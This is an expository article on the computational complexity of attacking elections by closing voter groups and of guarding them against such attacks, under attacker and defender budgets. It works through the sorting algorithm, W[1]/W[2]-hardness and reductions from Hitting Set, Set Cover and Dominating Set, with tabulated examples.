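# The computational complexity of attacking elections when attacker and defender have limited budgets

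## Voting rules, budgets and what computational hardness means

Computational social choice is the part of computer science that treats voting rules as algorithms. One question in the field is how much computation it takes to plan an attack on an election when both the attacker and the defender have limited budgets. For example, an attacker might be able to close three polling stations, while the authorities have the staff to reopen one. The attacker knows how people vote at every station and wants to choose three whose closure will change the result whichever one the authorities reopen.

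Suppose six stations choose between candidates A and B, and A's leads over B at the six are 7, 6, 5, 2, −3 and −5 votes, so that A wins by 12. The attacker can close three stations, and the authorities can then reopen one. The attacker can do no better than close the stations where A leads by 7, 6 and 5. The authorities reopen the one with the lead of 7, so A's lead falls by only 11 and A still wins by one vote. Now suppose the authorities move first and guard one station, which the attacker then cannot close. They guard the station with the lead of 7, the attacker closes those with leads of 6, 5 and 2, A's lead falls by 13, and B wins by one vote. The stations and budgets are the same in both cases, and each time the side that moves second gets the result it wants.

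With two candidates, sorting the stations by A's lead is enough to find the best move, whichever side moves first. No single ordering is enough for three or more candidates, because A may lead B but trail C at the same station. The attacker can also count on B to overtake A after one reopening and on C to do so after another.

Dey, Misra and colleagues (2019) put the problem in general form. A *voter group* is a set of voters, such as those of one polling station, that the attacker removes or the defender protects as a unit. The attacker can attack at most k_a groups and the defender can defend at most k_d. In *optimal attack*, the attacker commits first, and the problem is to decide whether the attacker can delete groups within these limits so that the winners change no matter which groups the defender then restores. In *optimal defence*, which Dey and colleagues took from earlier work by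 Yin and colleagues, the defender commits first, and the problem is to decide whether the defender can guard groups within the same limits so that the winners stay the same no matter which unguarded groups the attacker then deletes. "The winners" means the whole winning set, so a tie counts as a change. If A's lead in the example had been 11 votes, the same three closures would have left A and B tied after the reopening, and the attack would have succeeded.

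The main result of Dey and colleagues is that when both budgets are small, optimal defence is tractable but optimal attack is still W[1]-hard for every scoring rule and for the Condorcet rule.

### Scoring rules and the Condorcet rule

Each voter ranks all m candidates. For each m, a scoring rule specifies a score vector (α₁, α₂, …, α_m) whose entries never increase from left to right and whose first entry is larger than its last. A candidate gets αᵢ points from each voter who ranks them in position i, and all candidates with the highest total win. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0), which gives a point only for first place. Veto uses (1, …, 1, 0), which gives a point for every place except last. Borda uses (m−1, m−2, …, 0).

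An example election has ten voters and three candidates, A, B and C. Two voters rank A first, then B, then C; three rank A, C, B; four rank B, C, A; and one ranks C, B, A.

| Rule | Score vector | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Borda | (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 11 | 9 | B |
| Veto | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 7 | 8 | C |

The same ballots elect a different candidate under each rule, so an attack that works under one rule may be pointless under another. A theorem about "every scoring rule" has to hold for all such vectors. This is possible because multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, never changes the winners. Dey and colleagues therefore assume that each vector ends in 0 and that the last drop before the zeros is exactly 1, as in the three vectors in the table.

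The Condorcet rule uses only head-to-head comparisons. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. A candidate with a positive margin over every other candidate is the Condorcet winner, and the rule elects that candidate alone. If there is no Condorcet winner, Dey and colleagues declare all candidates winners. Among the ten voters above, A ties 5–5 with both B and C, while B beats C 6–4, so all three win. If one of the voters with the ranking A, C, B stays at home, B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 and becomes the only winner.

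When there is no Condorcet winner, *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) leaves the winning set empty instead of declaring every candidate a winner. The choice of convention does not affect optimal attack or optimal defence. With two or more candidates, both conventions give an outcome that differs from any single winner, so an attack that changes the outcome under one also changes it under the other.

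### What the attacker does and wants

In *control*, the attacker changes who takes part in the election, by adding or removing voters or candidates, and leaves the remaining ballots as they are. Closing a polling station, for example, removes voters. In *bribery*, the electorate stays the same and the attacker changes how people vote. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra) studies an outsider who pays certain voters to change their preferences. *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (Schierreich, 2024) distinguishes both from *manipulation*, in which voters misstate their own preferences to get a result they like better.

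An attack is *constructive* if it aims to elect a chosen candidate and *destructive* if it aims to stop one. When the original election has a single winner, optimal attack is destructive, since it succeeds with any result other than a sole victory for that candidate. The aim affects how hard an attack is to plan. For example, Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a fast algorithm for blocking a candidate under the Condorcet rule by deleting voters, but electing a candidate this way is computationally hard.

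In all these models, the attacker knows every ballot, which makes a hardness result stronger. Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that full information is a special case of any model in which the attacker may know more or less, so a problem that is hard with full information stays hard in the wider model.

### "There is" and "for every"

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm, and computer scientists treat these as the tractable ones. The length of the input depends on how one writes it down. Dey and colleagues describe a voter group by listing each different ballot with a count, so a million identical ballots need only one entry with a seven-digit count. Hemaspaandra and colleagues list every ballot separately. The shorter description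 reduces the number of steps a polynomial-time algorithm can take on the same election, and some problems with very few candidates are hard only because the vote counts can be enormous.

NP is the class of problems about whether something exists, where every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. An example is whether there is a set of k_a polling stations whose closure changes the winner, if nobody reopens any. The set itself is the proof, and recounting the votes without those stations checks it in polynomial time. Finding a proof may still take a very long time.

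The class coNP contains problems of the form "for every", such as whether the winner survives every closure of k_a stations. A "no" answer has a short proof, namely one set of k_a stations whose closure unseats the winner. Proving a "yes" answer may require checking all such sets.

Optimal attack combines the two forms, with "there is" first and "for every" second. There must be a set of closures such that, for every set of reopenings, the outcome changes. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with this structure whose final condition can be checked in polynomial time. Naming the stations to close no longer proves that the attack works, because a single set of reopenings that restores the original winner defeats it. If the attacker closes 40 stations and the authorities can reopen 20, there are about 138 billion ways to reopen exactly 20. Optimal defence has the same form, but a problem of this form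 is in NP if its "for every" part can be checked in polynomial time. Dey and colleagues observe that this is true of optimal defence under the rules defined above, because once the guards are in place, finding the best attack on the remaining groups takes only polynomial time.

Researchers use reductions to show that a problem is hard. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would then solve X as well, so Y is at least as hard as X. A proof that an election attack is hard therefore starts from a known hard problem, often one about graphs or sets, and builds an election in which a successful attack exists exactly when the original instance has a solution. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Likewise, a problem is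 coNP-hard if every problem in coNP reduces to it.

This kind of hardness is conditional on P and NP being different. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of NP, and nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which dates from 1971. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the great majority of scientists believe that P and NP differ. At the end of November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported only rumours of AI breakthroughs in mathematics in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

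### When the budgets are small

NP-hardness covers all inputs, including those in which the attacker can hit half of all polling stations. Real attackers have smaller budgets, and for any fixed budget, brute force runs in polynomial time. With 100 stations, an attacker can choose three to close in 161,700 ways. Checking each choice against every way the defender could reopen at most one station takes about 650,000 recounts, which a laptop can handle.

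Brute force becomes much slower when the budgets grow a little. If the attacker can close 10 stations out of 100 and the authorities can reopen up to 3, it needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ recounts, which would take 35 days at a billion recounts per second. With 1,000 stations and the same two budgets, it would take about 1.5 billion years. The number of sets to try grows roughly like n raised to the power k_a, where n is the number of stations and k_a is the attacker's budget.

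Parameterized complexity studies when one can avoid this. Each instance has an input of length n and a number k, the parameter, which one expects to be small. For n = 100 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^k · n steps needs 102,400 steps, while one that takes n^k needs 10²⁰. The ratio, about 9.8 × 10¹⁴, appears in a table that Downey uses to make the same point in *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer*. At a billion steps per second, the first algorithm takes a tenth of a millisecond and the second takes more than 3,000 years. Doubling n doubles the first running time and multiplies the second by 1,024.

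A problem with parameter k is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where f is any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on k. Any exponential growth in the running time then depends only on k. Membership in the class XP is a weaker guarantee, since it allows time f(k) · n^g(k), where the exponent can grow with k. Brute force puts optimal attack in XP when k_a is the parameter, but W[1]-hardness means that the problem is very likely not FPT.

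Vertex Cover is the usual first example of an FPT problem. The task is to decide whether a given graph has k vertices that together touch every edge. *Parameterized Algorithms*, by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, solves it with a search tree. At each step, the algorithm picks a vertex v that still has an edge. Any cover must contain either v or all of v's neighbours, so the algorithm tries both options and repeats the step on the remaining graph. Each option uses at least one of the k permitted vertices, so the tree has depth at most k and at most 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes. For k = 10, that is at most 2,047 nodes, regardless of the graph's size.

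For other problems nobody has found anything of the kind. Clique, which is to find k vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them, is the standard case. NP-hardness cannot explain the difference, since Vertex Cover and Clique are both NP-complete. The explanation needs a finer scale of classes:

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP.

The classes W[1] and W[2] come from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied by setting exactly k variables to true. The formula consists of clauses, and at least one of the alternatives listed in each clause must hold. The problem is complete for W[1] if each clause has at most three alternatives, and for W[2] if clauses can have any length. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in W[1], and likewise for W[2], so an FPT algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would make every problem in W[1] fixed-parameter tractable.

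Two arguments suggest that this cannot happen. Downey starts from another W[1]-complete problem, which is to decide whether a machine that may guess among many moves at each step can reach an accepting state within k steps. Such a machine has, in general, no structure to exploit, and there seems to be no way to avoid trying the roughly n^k paths. The second argument is more quantitative. Fomin and colleagues note that n^k is the best possible running time for Clique, up to a constant factor in the exponent, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the widely used assumption that a basic satisfiability problem takes exponential time.

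Reductions between parameterized problems must meet the extra condition that the new parameter depends only on the old one, not on the size of the input. A graph on 100 vertices has a clique of size 10 exactly when its complement, which has edges precisely where the original has none, contains 10 vertices with no edges between them. The parameter stays at 10, so this is a valid parameterized reduction from Clique to Independent Set. The other 90 vertices then form a vertex cover of the complement, which gives an ordinary reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover. But the parameter rises from 10 to 90, and would rise further in a larger graph, so this reduction does not show that Vertex Cover is W[1]-hard.

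Some problems are NP-hard even when the parameter is a constant. These problems are called *para-NP-hard*, and unless P = NP they have no XP algorithm. Graph colouring is an example when the parameter is the number of colours, because it is NP-complete to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a graph so that neighbours always differ. Election problems can likewise be para-NP-hard when the parameter is the number of candidates, because some are NP-hard with only three candidates.

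The parameter for an election attack problem can be k_a, k_d, both together, or the number of candidates. A hardness result for k_a and k_d together is stronger than one for either alone. Any algorithm that is fast whenever k_a is small is also fast whenever both budgets are small, so ruling out a fast algorithm for the second case also rules one out for the first. An algorithm, by contrast, is a stronger result if it needs only k_a to be small than if it needs both budgets to be small.

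A *kernel* is an instance that polynomial-time preprocessing has shrunk, without changing its answer, to a size bounded by a function of the parameter alone. In Vertex Cover, a vertex with more than k neighbours must belong to the cover, because otherwise all its neighbours would have to. The preprocessing takes such vertices into the cover, lowering k by one each time, until every remaining vertex has at most k neighbours. Then k vertices can cover at most k² edges, so a graph with more edges than that has no solution. For k = 10, the kernel has at most 100 edges. Every decidable FPT problem has a kernel, because if the input is longer than f(k), the FPT algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and otherwise the input is already small enough. This argument typically gives a kernel of exponential size. A *polynomial kernel* is smaller, with size at most a fixed power of k, but some FPT problems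 do not have one unless coNP is contained in NP/poly, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

### Four problems to reduce from

Most of the hardness proofs for election attacks start from one of four problems.

- Clique: given a graph and a number k, are there k vertices with an edge between every two of them?
- Hitting Set: given a collection of sets over a common universe and a number k, are there k elements of the universe such that every set contains at least one of them?
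- Set Cover: given a collection of sets over a common universe and a number k, are there k sets that together contain every element?
- k-Sum: given a list of positive integers, a number k and a target M, do some k of the integers add up to exactly M?

Clique, k-Sum, Hitting Set and Set Cover are all NP-complete. With k as the parameter, Clique and k-Sum are complete for W[1], while Hitting Set and Set Cover are complete for W[2]. Set Cover is Hitting Set with the roles of sets and elements exchanged. The two levels come from the kind of condition a solution must meet. Each condition in Clique concerns just two of the chosen vertices, whereas each condition in Hitting Set requires at least one element from a list that can be as long as the universe.

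### Hardness as a protection

A hardness proof is usually bad news in computer science, but it can be welcome in voting theory because no reasonable voting rule can make manipulation impossible. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, any rule that always picks a single winner, gives every candidate some chance of winning and does not simply follow one fixed voter will sometimes let a voter gain by casting a false ballot.

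In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed making manipulation impractical. They first showed that, under plurality, Borda and several other common rules, a simple greedy method finds a successful false ballot whenever one exists. They then examined a rule that chess federations have used in tournaments, which ranks candidates by their head-to-head victories and breaks ties in favour of the candidate whose beaten opponents did best. Computing the winner is easy, but deciding whether a single voter can manipulate the result is NP-complete. Placing a favourite at the top of the ballot may raise the scores of that favourite's rivals, so the manipulator cannot choose the ballot positions one at a time.

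*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, published in 1992 by the same three authors, extended the idea to control. Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe the attacker in this setting as the chair of the election, who wants a particular candidate to win and can add, remove or partition candidates or voters. Bartholdi and colleagues examined seven such powers under plurality and the Condorcet rule. In some cases the chair could never succeed, and in others a fast algorithm could work out what the chair should do. In the remaining cases the problem was NP-complete, which they counted as resistance to control. Later authors applied this "complexity shield", as Schierreich calls it, to bribery and many other attacks, although NP-completeness concerns the worst case and leaves open how hard a typical election is to attack. In the 1992 model, no defender opposes the chair, who removes individual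 voters rather than whole polling stations.

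## Deleting voter groups when nobody defends

In the simplest version of the problem, the attacker may close up to k_a polling stations, and nobody guards or reopens any of them. Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues solved this version for plurality in *Optimally Protecting Elections* (2016) and developed the model further in *Optimal defense against election control by deleting voter groups* (2018). They were motivated by the fact that a bomb or a disabled voting machine stops everyone who votes in the same place. *Ballot Boxes Found In Fields After Polling Station Ransacked At Marutla* (Hoskote, 2026), for example, describes how attackers ransacked a polling station in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in November 2026 and its ballot boxes turned up in fields. The authorities ordered a repoll, but in the model without a defender the votes would have been lost.

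The voters fall into n non-overlapping groups, and the attacker knows how many votes each candidate has in each group. For plurality, the attacker needs only these tallies. Deleting a group of any size uses one unit of the budget. Yin and colleagues, too, count a tie as a success for a destructive attacker.

### The sorting algorithm

Call the original winner w. The attacker considers one rival c at a time and does the following.

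1. In every group, subtract c's votes from w's votes. The result is w's lead over c in that group, and it is negative where c is ahead.
2. Sort the groups from the largest lead to the smallest.
3. Delete the first k_a groups, or fewer if the positive leads run out earlier.
4. Add up the leads in the remaining groups. If the sum is zero or less, c has caught up and the attack works.

If the attack fails against c, the attacker starts again with the next rival. If it fails against every rival, no attack within the budget can succeed.

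Take five stations, three candidates and k_a = 2.

| Station | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 4 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 55 | −5 | −35 |
| Total | 205 | 125 | 170 | 80 | 35 |

A wins with 205 votes, 80 more than B and 35 more than C. Closing stations 3 and 4, where A's leads over C are largest, makes C the winner with 155 votes to A's 130 and B's 60. Closing stations 1 and 2, where A has the most votes and the largest leads over B, would leave A 5 votes ahead of B and still ahead of C. No single closure would be enough, since A's largest lead at any one station is 40 votes over B and 30 over C.

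To see why the algorithm never misses an attack, write ℓᵢ for w's lead over c in group i and L for the sum of all these leads. If the attacker deletes a set S of groups, w's remaining lead over c is

L − Σ ℓᵢ, with the sum running over the groups i in S.

For each rival c, the algorithm deletes the groups with the k_a largest positive leads for w over c. No other choice of at most k_a groups reduces w's total lead over c by more, so if c still trails, c trails after every permitted deletion. The algorithm can test each rival separately because w stops being the sole winner exactly when at least one rival catches up. The attack still succeeds if a third candidate ends up ahead of both w and c, because the attacker only wants to stop w.

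For each rival, computing the leads and adding them each take about n steps, and sorting them takes about n log n. With |C| candidates, the total is O(|C| n log n), the bound that Yin and colleagues give. For ten candidates and 1,000 stations, this is roughly 90,000 comparisons, whatever the attacker's budget. Full sorting isn't necessary, because the k_a largest numbers in a list can be found in linear time. Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017) give a greedy algorithm of the same kind in *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*. Its running time is proportional to the number of candidates times the size of the input.

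The algorithm printed by Yin and colleagues differs from the one above in two details. It always deletes exactly k_a groups, and it tests whether c is strictly ahead, although a tie is enough under their tie-breaking rule. Together these details can make it fail to find a successful attack. Suppose k_a = 2 and there are only two groups, in which w leads c by 3 and −2. Deleting only the first group puts c ahead by 2. The printed algorithm deletes both, which leaves no votes, so the candidates tie and the strict test fails. Steps 3 and 4 above avoid this without affecting the running time.

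### From plurality to other rules

The proof uses only two facts about plurality. The lead of w over c in the whole election is the sum of its leads over c in the groups, and w is the sole winner exactly when it leads every rival. Both facts also hold for every scoring rule, if the lead is measured in points, and for the Condorcet rule, if the lead is the head-to-head margin. Dey and colleagues observe that the plurality algorithm extends easily to any scoring rule, and they handle the Condorcet rule in the same way.

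The attacker now needs the voters' full rankings, not just their first choices, because the same ballots give different leads under different voting rules. For example, a group of four voters might all rank B first, then C, then A.

| Rule | B's lead over A | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 | 4 |
| Veto | 4 | 0 |
| Borda | 8 | 4 |
| Condorcet (head-to-head margin) | 4 | 4 |

An attacker who wants C to catch B would gain nothing from deleting this group under veto, but four points under plurality or Borda. Once the leads are computed, the sorting and the final test are the same for all four rules. The algorithm also handles very large vote counts efficiently, because it only adds, subtracts and compares them. When every group contains a single voter, the method solves the problem of deleting individual voters, as the earlier algorithm of Hemaspaandra and colleagues does.

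The argument so far assumes that the election initially has a single winner. Under a scoring rule, joint winners make the attack easier. If two of them have different scores in some group, deleting that group breaks their tie. If their scores are equal in every group, the attacker can treat them as one candidate and sort the groups by its margin over each of the others, as before. Under the Condorcet rule, if all candidates win at the start, the attacker can change the outcome only by creating a Condorcet winner. Sorting by one margin at a time is then not enough to decide whether the attack can succeed, because the same deletions must leave one candidate beating all the others.

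The groups also have to be disjoint. Kellerhals and colleagues study a more general model in which each voter has a *bundle* of associated voters who leave the election with that voter, for example because a speaker persuaded them all to stay home. When two bundles share voters, deleting both removes the shared voters only once, so the leads in the two bundles can't simply be added. This makes the destructive problem W[2]-hard in the number of deleted bundles, even with two candidates.

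Their proof starts from Dominating Set, a W[2]-complete problem that asks for h vertices of a graph such that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. Each vertex becomes a voter for A, whose bundle consists of that voter and the voters of all neighbouring vertices. B has a single voter in a separate bundle. B beats A only if the attacker deletes all of A's voters, and deleting h bundles can achieve this exactly when the graph has a dominating set of size h. Polling stations avoid this difficulty if each voter belongs to only one.

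### Electing a chosen candidate

Suppose the attacker in the five-station example wants B to win and can close three stations. This is enough for B to catch either A or C, but not both. B trails A by 80 votes, and A's combined lead over B is that large in only two sets of three stations. Closing stations 1, 2 and 3 leaves A and B with 55 votes each, but C has 60. Closing 1, 2 and 4 leaves A and B with 60 each, but C has 65. Closing only 1 and 2 puts B ahead of C by 90 votes to 70, but A has 95.

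A destructive attack succeeds if at least one rival catches the winner, so the attacker can try a different set of stations for each rival and use whichever works. In a constructive attack, the same set of stations must bring the chosen candidate past every rival. The best set against one rival may be poor against another, and running the sorting algorithm once per rival produces separate lists with no way to combine them.

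Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, proved that constructive deletion of voter groups is NP-complete even for plurality. In their model, each voter has a colour, and the attacker must delete all voters of a colour or none. They reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the given three-element sets contain every element exactly once. Without groups, the problem is in P, because each voter supports only one candidate and the attacker can add up how many supporters each rival has to lose.

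Erdélyi and colleagues limit the number of deleted voters, whereas Yin and colleagues limit the number of deleted groups. The sorting algorithm can fail when the budget counts voters. With a budget of 100 voters, deleting two stations of 50 voters where the winner leads by 9 in each is better than deleting one station of 100 voters where the winner leads by 10, although the larger station comes first in the sorted list. Yin and colleagues nevertheless cite the NP-completeness result for their own model. Kellerhals and colleagues give a proof that fits a budget of groups, showing that the constructive problem is both NP-hard and W[2]-hard with k_a as the parameter.

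This proof also starts from Dominating Set. Each vertex of the graph becomes both a rival and a voter group. A vertex's group contains one voter for its own rival and one for each neighbour's rival. Let Δ be the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has. One extra group contains all Δ votes for the chosen candidate P, plus any votes a rival needs to reach a total of Δ + 1. P does at least as well as every rival in this group, so deleting it never helps. P has no votes in the other groups and stays at Δ, so every rival has to lose at least one vote.

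For example, take four vertices in a row, so that Δ = 2. P has two votes and each of the four rivals has three.

| Group | P | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Rival 3 | Rival 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertex 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertex 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Deleting a single group that contains one of a rival's voters is enough to bring that rival down to P's level, but no single deletion works against all four rivals. Deleting the groups of vertices 1 and 2 leaves rival 4 with three votes, so P still loses. These vertices are not a dominating set, because vertex 4 is adjacent to neither. Vertices 2 and 3 are a dominating set, so deleting their groups takes at least one vote from every rival. P then ties for first place, which counts as a win in this model. In general,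 k_a deletions can make P a winner exactly when the graph has a dominating set of at most k_a vertices.

The hardness depends on groups whose deletion takes votes from many rivals at once. If every group has at most two voters, Kellerhals and colleagues solve the constructive problem in polynomial time. The attacker leaves alone any group with a voter for P, and each remaining two-voter group acts like an edge between the two rivals its members support. The attacker must then choose the fewest edges that take enough votes from every rival. This problem is related to matching and can be solved with fast algorithms.

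### What remains when a defender appears

Optimal attack with k_d = 0 is the destructive problem, so the sorting algorithm solves it in polynomial time under every scoring rule, and under the Condorcet rule whenever there is a Condorcet winner. The answer to optimal defence with k_d = 0 is yes exactly when the algorithm finds no attack. If the defender protects some groups in advance, the attacker excludes them and sorts the rest. A search tree for optimal defence can repeat this step each time it protects another group.

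In Optimal attack, the attacker's aim is still destructive when k_d is positive, and the elections in the hardness proofs of Dey and colleagues all start with a single winner. The difficulty of attacking them must therefore come from the defender. In the five-station example, closing stations 3 and 4 makes C the winner only if both stay closed. If the authorities reopen station 3, A wins again with 170 votes to C's 165.

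## Guarding voter groups before the attack

In the five-station example, the authorities can save A's victory by reopening one station after the attack, but guarding one station beforehand is not enough. A leads C by 5, 5, 30, 30 and −35 votes at stations 1 to 5, or 35 in total. If the authorities guard station 3, the attacker closes stations 1 and 4, and A and C tie with 110 votes each. Guarding station 4 fails in the same way, and guarding any other station lets the attacker close stations 3 and 4, as in the original attack. With two guards, the authorities can protect both 3 and 4. The most damaging attack left is to close stations 1 and 2, but A still wins with 95 votes to B's 90 and C's 70.

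An instance of optimal defence consists of voter groups G₁, …, Gₙ, the attacker's budget k_a and the defender's budget k_d. The answer is yes if the defender can guard a set D of at most k_d groups such that removing any set X of at most k_a groups outside D does not change the winners. Guarding an additional group never helps the attacker, so the defender may as well use the whole budget.

The set D of guarded groups is a short proof of a yes answer. If the election starts with a single winner w, one run of the sorting algorithm on the groups outside D checks this proof, so optimal defence is in NP.

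Under the Condorcet rule, this check requires the election to start with a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the attacker has to create one by deleting voter groups. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even approximate the smallest number of deletions needed. The NP membership of optimal defence and the search tree described below therefore apply to Condorcet elections that start with a winner.

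A similar difficulty arises when the attacker wants to elect a particular candidate, because finding the best attack on the unguarded groups is then NP-complete even for plurality. Yin and colleagues prove that deciding whether k_d guards can prevent such a constructive attack is coNP-hard. They reduce from Set Cover, constructing an election that k_d guards cannot protect exactly when a cover of the required size exists.

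### Guards as a hitting set

Even for a destructive attack, choosing which groups to guard is much harder than checking whether a given choice works. Every successful attack is a set of at most k_a groups, and the defender must guard at least one group in each of these sets, so the guarded groups must form a hitting set for the collection of all successful attacks. Yin and colleagues prove that optimal defence is NP-complete for plurality by showing that any Hitting Set instance can arise in this way.

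Their reduction makes each element of the universe a voter group and each set a rival of w. Group i contains one voter for w and one voter for each rival whose set does not contain i. So w leads a rival by one vote in each group whose element is in the rival's set, and ties with that rival in every other group. For the universe {1, 2, 3} and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2}, Yin and colleagues give the following votes.

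| Group | Rival {1, 2} | Rival {2, 3} | Rival {2} | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The defender can guard one group, and the attacker can delete two. If the defender guards group 2, the attacker can delete groups 1 and 3, but w still wins group 2 by one vote to none. If the defender guards group 1, the attacker deletes the other two and w ties with the rivals {2, 3} and {2}. If the defender guards group 3, the attacker again deletes the other two and w ties with {1, 2} and {2}. Guarding group 2 is the only defense that works, and 2 is the only element that hits all three sets.

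In general, the defender can guard k groups, where k is the maximum size allowed for the hitting set, and the attacker can delete the other n − k. If the guarded groups form a hitting set, each rival's set contains a guarded group in which w leads that rival by one vote. No group gives any rival a lead over w, so w still wins. If some rival's set contains no guarded group, the attacker can delete every group in that set. That rival then ties with w in all the remaining groups, so w is no longer the sole winner.

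The number of guards equals the size of the hitting set, so this is also a parameterized reduction with k_d as the parameter. Dey and colleagues point out in *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* that the proof by Yin and colleagues therefore shows optimal defence is W[2]-hard in k_d for plurality. Checking every set of k_d guards takes polynomial time for any fixed k_d, but the exponent very likely has to grow with k_d.

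The attacker in this election can delete every voter group the defender leaves unguarded. In *Protecting Elections with Minimal Resource Consumption*, Li, Jiang and Wu study this case for plurality and ask how few guards are enough. They show that finding this number is NP-hard and give a fast algorithm that uses at most |C| − 1 times as many guards as necessary, where |C| is the number of candidates. The algorithm takes the rivals one at a time and guards the groups where w's lead over that rival is largest, until w is safe from that rival. The bound holds because there are |C| − 1 rivals, and a complete defence needs at least as many guards as the smallest defence against each one.

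The algorithm can use too many guards because it may choose one that protects against only one rival when another would protect against several. In the table above, w has equal leads over the rival {1, 2} in groups 1 and 2, so the algorithm may guard group 1. It may then guard group 3 against the rival {2, 3}, and it finally has to guard group 2 against the rival {2}. Guarding group 2 alone would have been enough, so the algorithm uses three times as many guards as necessary, the full factor of |C| − 1 for four candidates. In simulations by Li and colleagues with random vote tallies, the algorithm came close to the optimum.

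### Other scoring rules and the Condorcet rule

Extending the reduction to Borda and veto takes more care because each ballot under those rules gives points to several candidates at once. For an election with m candidates, Dey and colleagues use a block of m ballots that moves exactly one point from a candidate x to a candidate y.

The block starts as the m rotations of a single ranking that places x directly ahead of y. Every candidate occupies every position once, so all scores are equal. On one of these ballots, x is just before the last drop in the score vector and y is just after it. This drop is exactly one point in a normalised vector, so swapping x and y on that ballot gives y one more point and x one fewer. With three candidates under Borda, the ballots are xyz, yzx and zxy, and each candidate has 3 points. Swapping x and y on the last ballot gives y 4 points, z 3 and x 2.

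Such blocks are enough to rebuild the Hitting Set election. If m − 1 of them each move a point from x to a different candidate, x loses m − 1 points and everyone else gains one, so x falls m points behind the others, who stay tied with each other. Group i contains m − 1 such blocks for the rival of every set that contains i, so w leads those rivals by m points and ties with the rest. These are the leads from the plurality election multiplied by m, so the same guards succeed.

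Under the Condorcet rule, two voters are enough to create each such lead. One ranks w first, the rival c second, and the other candidates below them in some order. The other ranks those candidates in reverse order, followed by w and then c. Both voters prefer w to c, but they cancel each other out in every other head-to-head comparison. If group i contains one such pair for every set that includes i, w's margin over each rival is 2 in the groups that belong to the rival's set and 0 in the others. If the defender guards no group in a set, the attacker can reduce w's margin over the corresponding rival to zero, so that w is no longer the Condorcet winner.

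Dey and colleagues prove that choosing which voter groups to guard is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the defender's budget k_d, for every scoring rule and for the Condorcet rule. In the elections used to prove this, only the defender's budget is small.

### When only the attacker's budget is small

For the opposite case, Dey and colleagues reduce from Set Cover, which is the problem of deciding whether k of t given sets cover all the elements. Each set becomes a voter group, and each element becomes a rival of w. The attacker can delete k_a = k groups, and the defender can guard k_d = t − k. The construction makes the groups that the defender can safely leave unguarded correspond to a set cover.

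In the group for a set S, w ties with each rival whose element belongs to S and leads every other rival by 2. One extra group adjusts the totals so that w leads every rival by 2k − 1 in the whole election. The table gives w's lead over each rival when the elements are a, b, c and d, the sets are {a, b}, {c, d}, {a, c} and {b}, and k = 2.

| Group | Over a | Over b | Over c | Over d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
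| {a, b} | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {c, d} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {b} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The sets {a, b} and {c, d} form a cover, so the defender guards the groups of the other two sets. If the attacker deletes both unguarded set groups, w's lead over each rival falls from 3 to 1. If the defender instead guards the groups of {a, b} and {b}, the attacker deletes those of {c, d} and {a, c}. Neither set contains b, so w's lead over b falls from 3 to −1.

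The same arithmetic works for any k. w starts with a lead of 2k − 1 over each rival, and deleting k set groups lowers that lead by 2 for each deleted set that does not contain the rival's element. If none of the k sets contains the element, the lead falls by 2k to −1. If at least one does, the lead falls by at most 2(k − 1) and stays at 1 or more. A defence with t − k guards therefore exists exactly when some k sets cover every element.

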